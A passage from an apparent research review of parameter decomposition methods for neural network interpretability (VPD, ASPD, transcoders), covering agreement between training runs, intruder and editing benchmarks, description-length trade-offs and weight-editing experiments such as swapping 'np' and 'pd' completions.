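| Cross-layer transcoder latents | Model output | 0.35 |
| VPD read directions | Model output | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | Model output | 0.48 |
| Whole VPD pieces | Model output | 0.28 |

A cross-layer transcoder writes to several later layers as well as its own. Before training, the figures for VPD were about 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole pieces, so different runs find something in common. Whole pieces score lower because each is a rank-one matrix, and the cosine between two such matrices is the cosine between their read directions multiplied by the cosine between their write directions.

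The transcoders that had to match only their own layer agreed best, and the order of the table is the reverse of what we would expect if using more of the computation led to one answer. This may be because matching a layer's whole output fixes every direction in it, including those that later layers ignore. Training on the model's output leaves those directions free, just as a filter gives us no reason to prefer a basis for the part of a signal it removes. Another possible reason is that the transcoders had about 4,000 latents for layers with 3,072 neurons. If many of the latents were copies of neurons, as in Gemma, they would recur.

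Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They suggest that a whole space of decompositions may describe the network equally faithfully, rather than a single set of true mechanisms. Other methods of studying computation also allow more than one answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that searches for circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters return circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function.

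Some of the disagreement may be harmless. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, list several possible causes. If a mechanism copies a whole plane, its pieces can point along any two directions that span the plane, and only their sum is meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in SAEs, where unstable atoms still span similar subspaces. Attention also allows different decompositions, because applying the same rotation to the vectors that two matrices write leaves the inner product between them unchanged. Incomplete training can also make runs differ.

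If shared planes were the main cause, grouping the pieces that belong together should improve agreement. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this, and average agreement rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. But they hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so the test doesn't rule out shared planes as the main cause.

Vigouroux and Sharkey found much better agreement when they decomposed the same model but looked only for the pieces needed to complete two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Everything else went into Δ. Two seeds gave strongly similar pieces, especially in their read directions. But this decomposition used only 77 pieces, while the full one needed 1,708 for the same prompts. Pieces that always act together on two prompts can merge into one, so part of the agreement may come from describing the mechanism more coarsely.

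### Tying weights to activation features

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) start from the premise that parameter decompositions are not unique without a further constraint, so they tie each piece of a weight matrix to one feature of the activations. An SAE-like encoder produces a sparse code, and each latent in the code both helps to rebuild the activations and switches one weight piece on or off. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and in the output of the weight matrix. It doesn't require the unneeded pieces to be removable in any combination.

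A transcoder is a special case in which a single vector determines both when a piece is active and how much it contributes. Cao and colleagues' method, ASPD, separates the two, which gives the pieces more freedom. They tested it on one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B.

In the intruder test, a language model gets four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In the editing test, Cao and colleagues removed the pieces that most affected a chosen activation feature and measured what share of the total change fell on that feature. They divided this share by the share they got from removing randomly chosen pieces, so a score of 1 is no better than chance.

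| Test | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Intruder | Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Intruder | VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Editing | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing | Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Editing | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD was close to chance on the two larger models. Ignoring pieces with low importance, as Bushnaq's team recommend, raised its intruder score to 53% on GPT-2 but barely helped on the other models. This is a serious problem for using VPD on larger models, although the cause may be the training rather than the four requirements.

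ASPD's higher editing score on Qwen came mostly from how badly random edits did. Only about 5% of the total change fell on the chosen feature with ASPD, almost the same as with the transcoder. Taking the features from a separately trained SAE also favours methods that search for SAE-like features.

These tests measure whether the pieces are interpretable and editable, not whether different runs find the same ones. Tying the weights to an SAE-like code rules out many decompositions, but the code is also learned in training. If the code changes with the seed or the number of latents, as SAE codes do, the weight pieces will probably change too.

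It is also unclear whether the two approaches can be combined. When Cao and colleagues trained a transcoder to tolerate random removals as well, its intruder score fell from 54% to 18% on GPT-2 and from 60% to 22% on Qwen. They still think the requirement is valuable because it should prevent feature splitting and let people edit pieces independently.

### What kind of description should be short?

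All these methods look for short descriptions, but of different things. An SAE gives a short description of an activation vector by listing the active latents and their strengths. VPD gives a short description of the weights that an input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that researchers want a short description of the computation itself, including what happens at the nonlinearities, and that neither of these is quite that. They regard the length of the weight description as a stand-in and say that nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

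Even for weights, the answer depends on whom the description is for. When Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces into larger mechanisms, they charge

log₂ k + αr

each time a group is needed, where k is the number of groups and r is the number of rank-one pieces in the group. The first term is the cost of naming the group to someone who already has the full list. The second is the cost of showing the pieces to someone who wants to understand one input by itself. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

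With 1,024 groups, naming one takes 10 bits. If two pieces are each needed at 100 positions, 50 of them shared, describing them separately takes 200(10 + α) bits. Describing them as one merged group, which is needed at 150 positions, takes 150(10 + 2α) bits.

| α | Separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 4,500 |

So the network has one mechanism if α is 2 and two if α is 10, although the weights and the data are the same. Both values are reasonable, since a lower α suits a catalogue of the whole network and a higher one suits someone tracing a single answer. An engineer looking for the best basis faces a similar choice between entropy and other criteria.

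### Can edits settle the choice?

Unlike a code for a sound, a decomposition of a network implies predictions that we can test by changing the network. If a piece isn't needed for some input, removing it shouldn't change the output for that input. If a piece reads "numpy" and writes "np", giving it a different write direction should change what the model outputs after "numpy".

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested a claim of the second kind on a larger model with 12 layers. They chose a pair of pieces in an attention layer and another pair in an MLP in advance, then swapped the write directions within each pair. As predicted, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where it would have written "np" or "pd" for other reasons. This is good evidence for the decomposition, because training had not optimised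 the decomposition for such swaps. But it is an easy case, since the model had memorised two short phrases.

They also decomposed the model using only the two prompts. This simpler method reproduced the model's answers to those prompts, but removing its pieces badly disrupted other predictions. Edits can therefore distinguish between two decompositions that explain the same outputs equally well.

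A successful edit is weaker evidence on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one VPD piece so that their model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples got the same result with fewer side effects. The fine-tuning still relied on the decomposition for its examples, which were short passages around the places where the piece was needed. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that they picked a task that looked promising.

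The shortest description can even lead to a wrong prediction. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number in two separate attention layers, either of which was enough. Parameter decomposition missed many of the duplicate pieces, since leaving them out makes the description shorter. If someone tried to erase the copying ability by removing the pieces it lists, the network could still copy. A decomposition of how the four-layer model processes CSS, the language that styles web pages, shows early signs of the same problem.

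Other choices make no difference to any prediction. If a network copies a plane and its inputs are spread evenly over the plane, the pieces along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both needed for almost every input, and so are the pieces along any other two orthogonal directions. We can use either pair to predict correctly what happens when we remove one of its pieces. The same holds for the two values of α, since grouping the pieces differently doesn't change what any of them does. Edits can show that a decomposition is wrong about which parts the network needs, but several decompositions may pass every such test. We then have to choose among them by length or convenience.

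Purpose also affects how strict the tests should be. VPD fails if we search hard enough for harmful removals, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a perfect score would be the wrong goal. They suggest asking which removals people would realistically want to make, and on which inputs. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology needs the rest of the model to keep working after that removal, but not after every other combination of removals.
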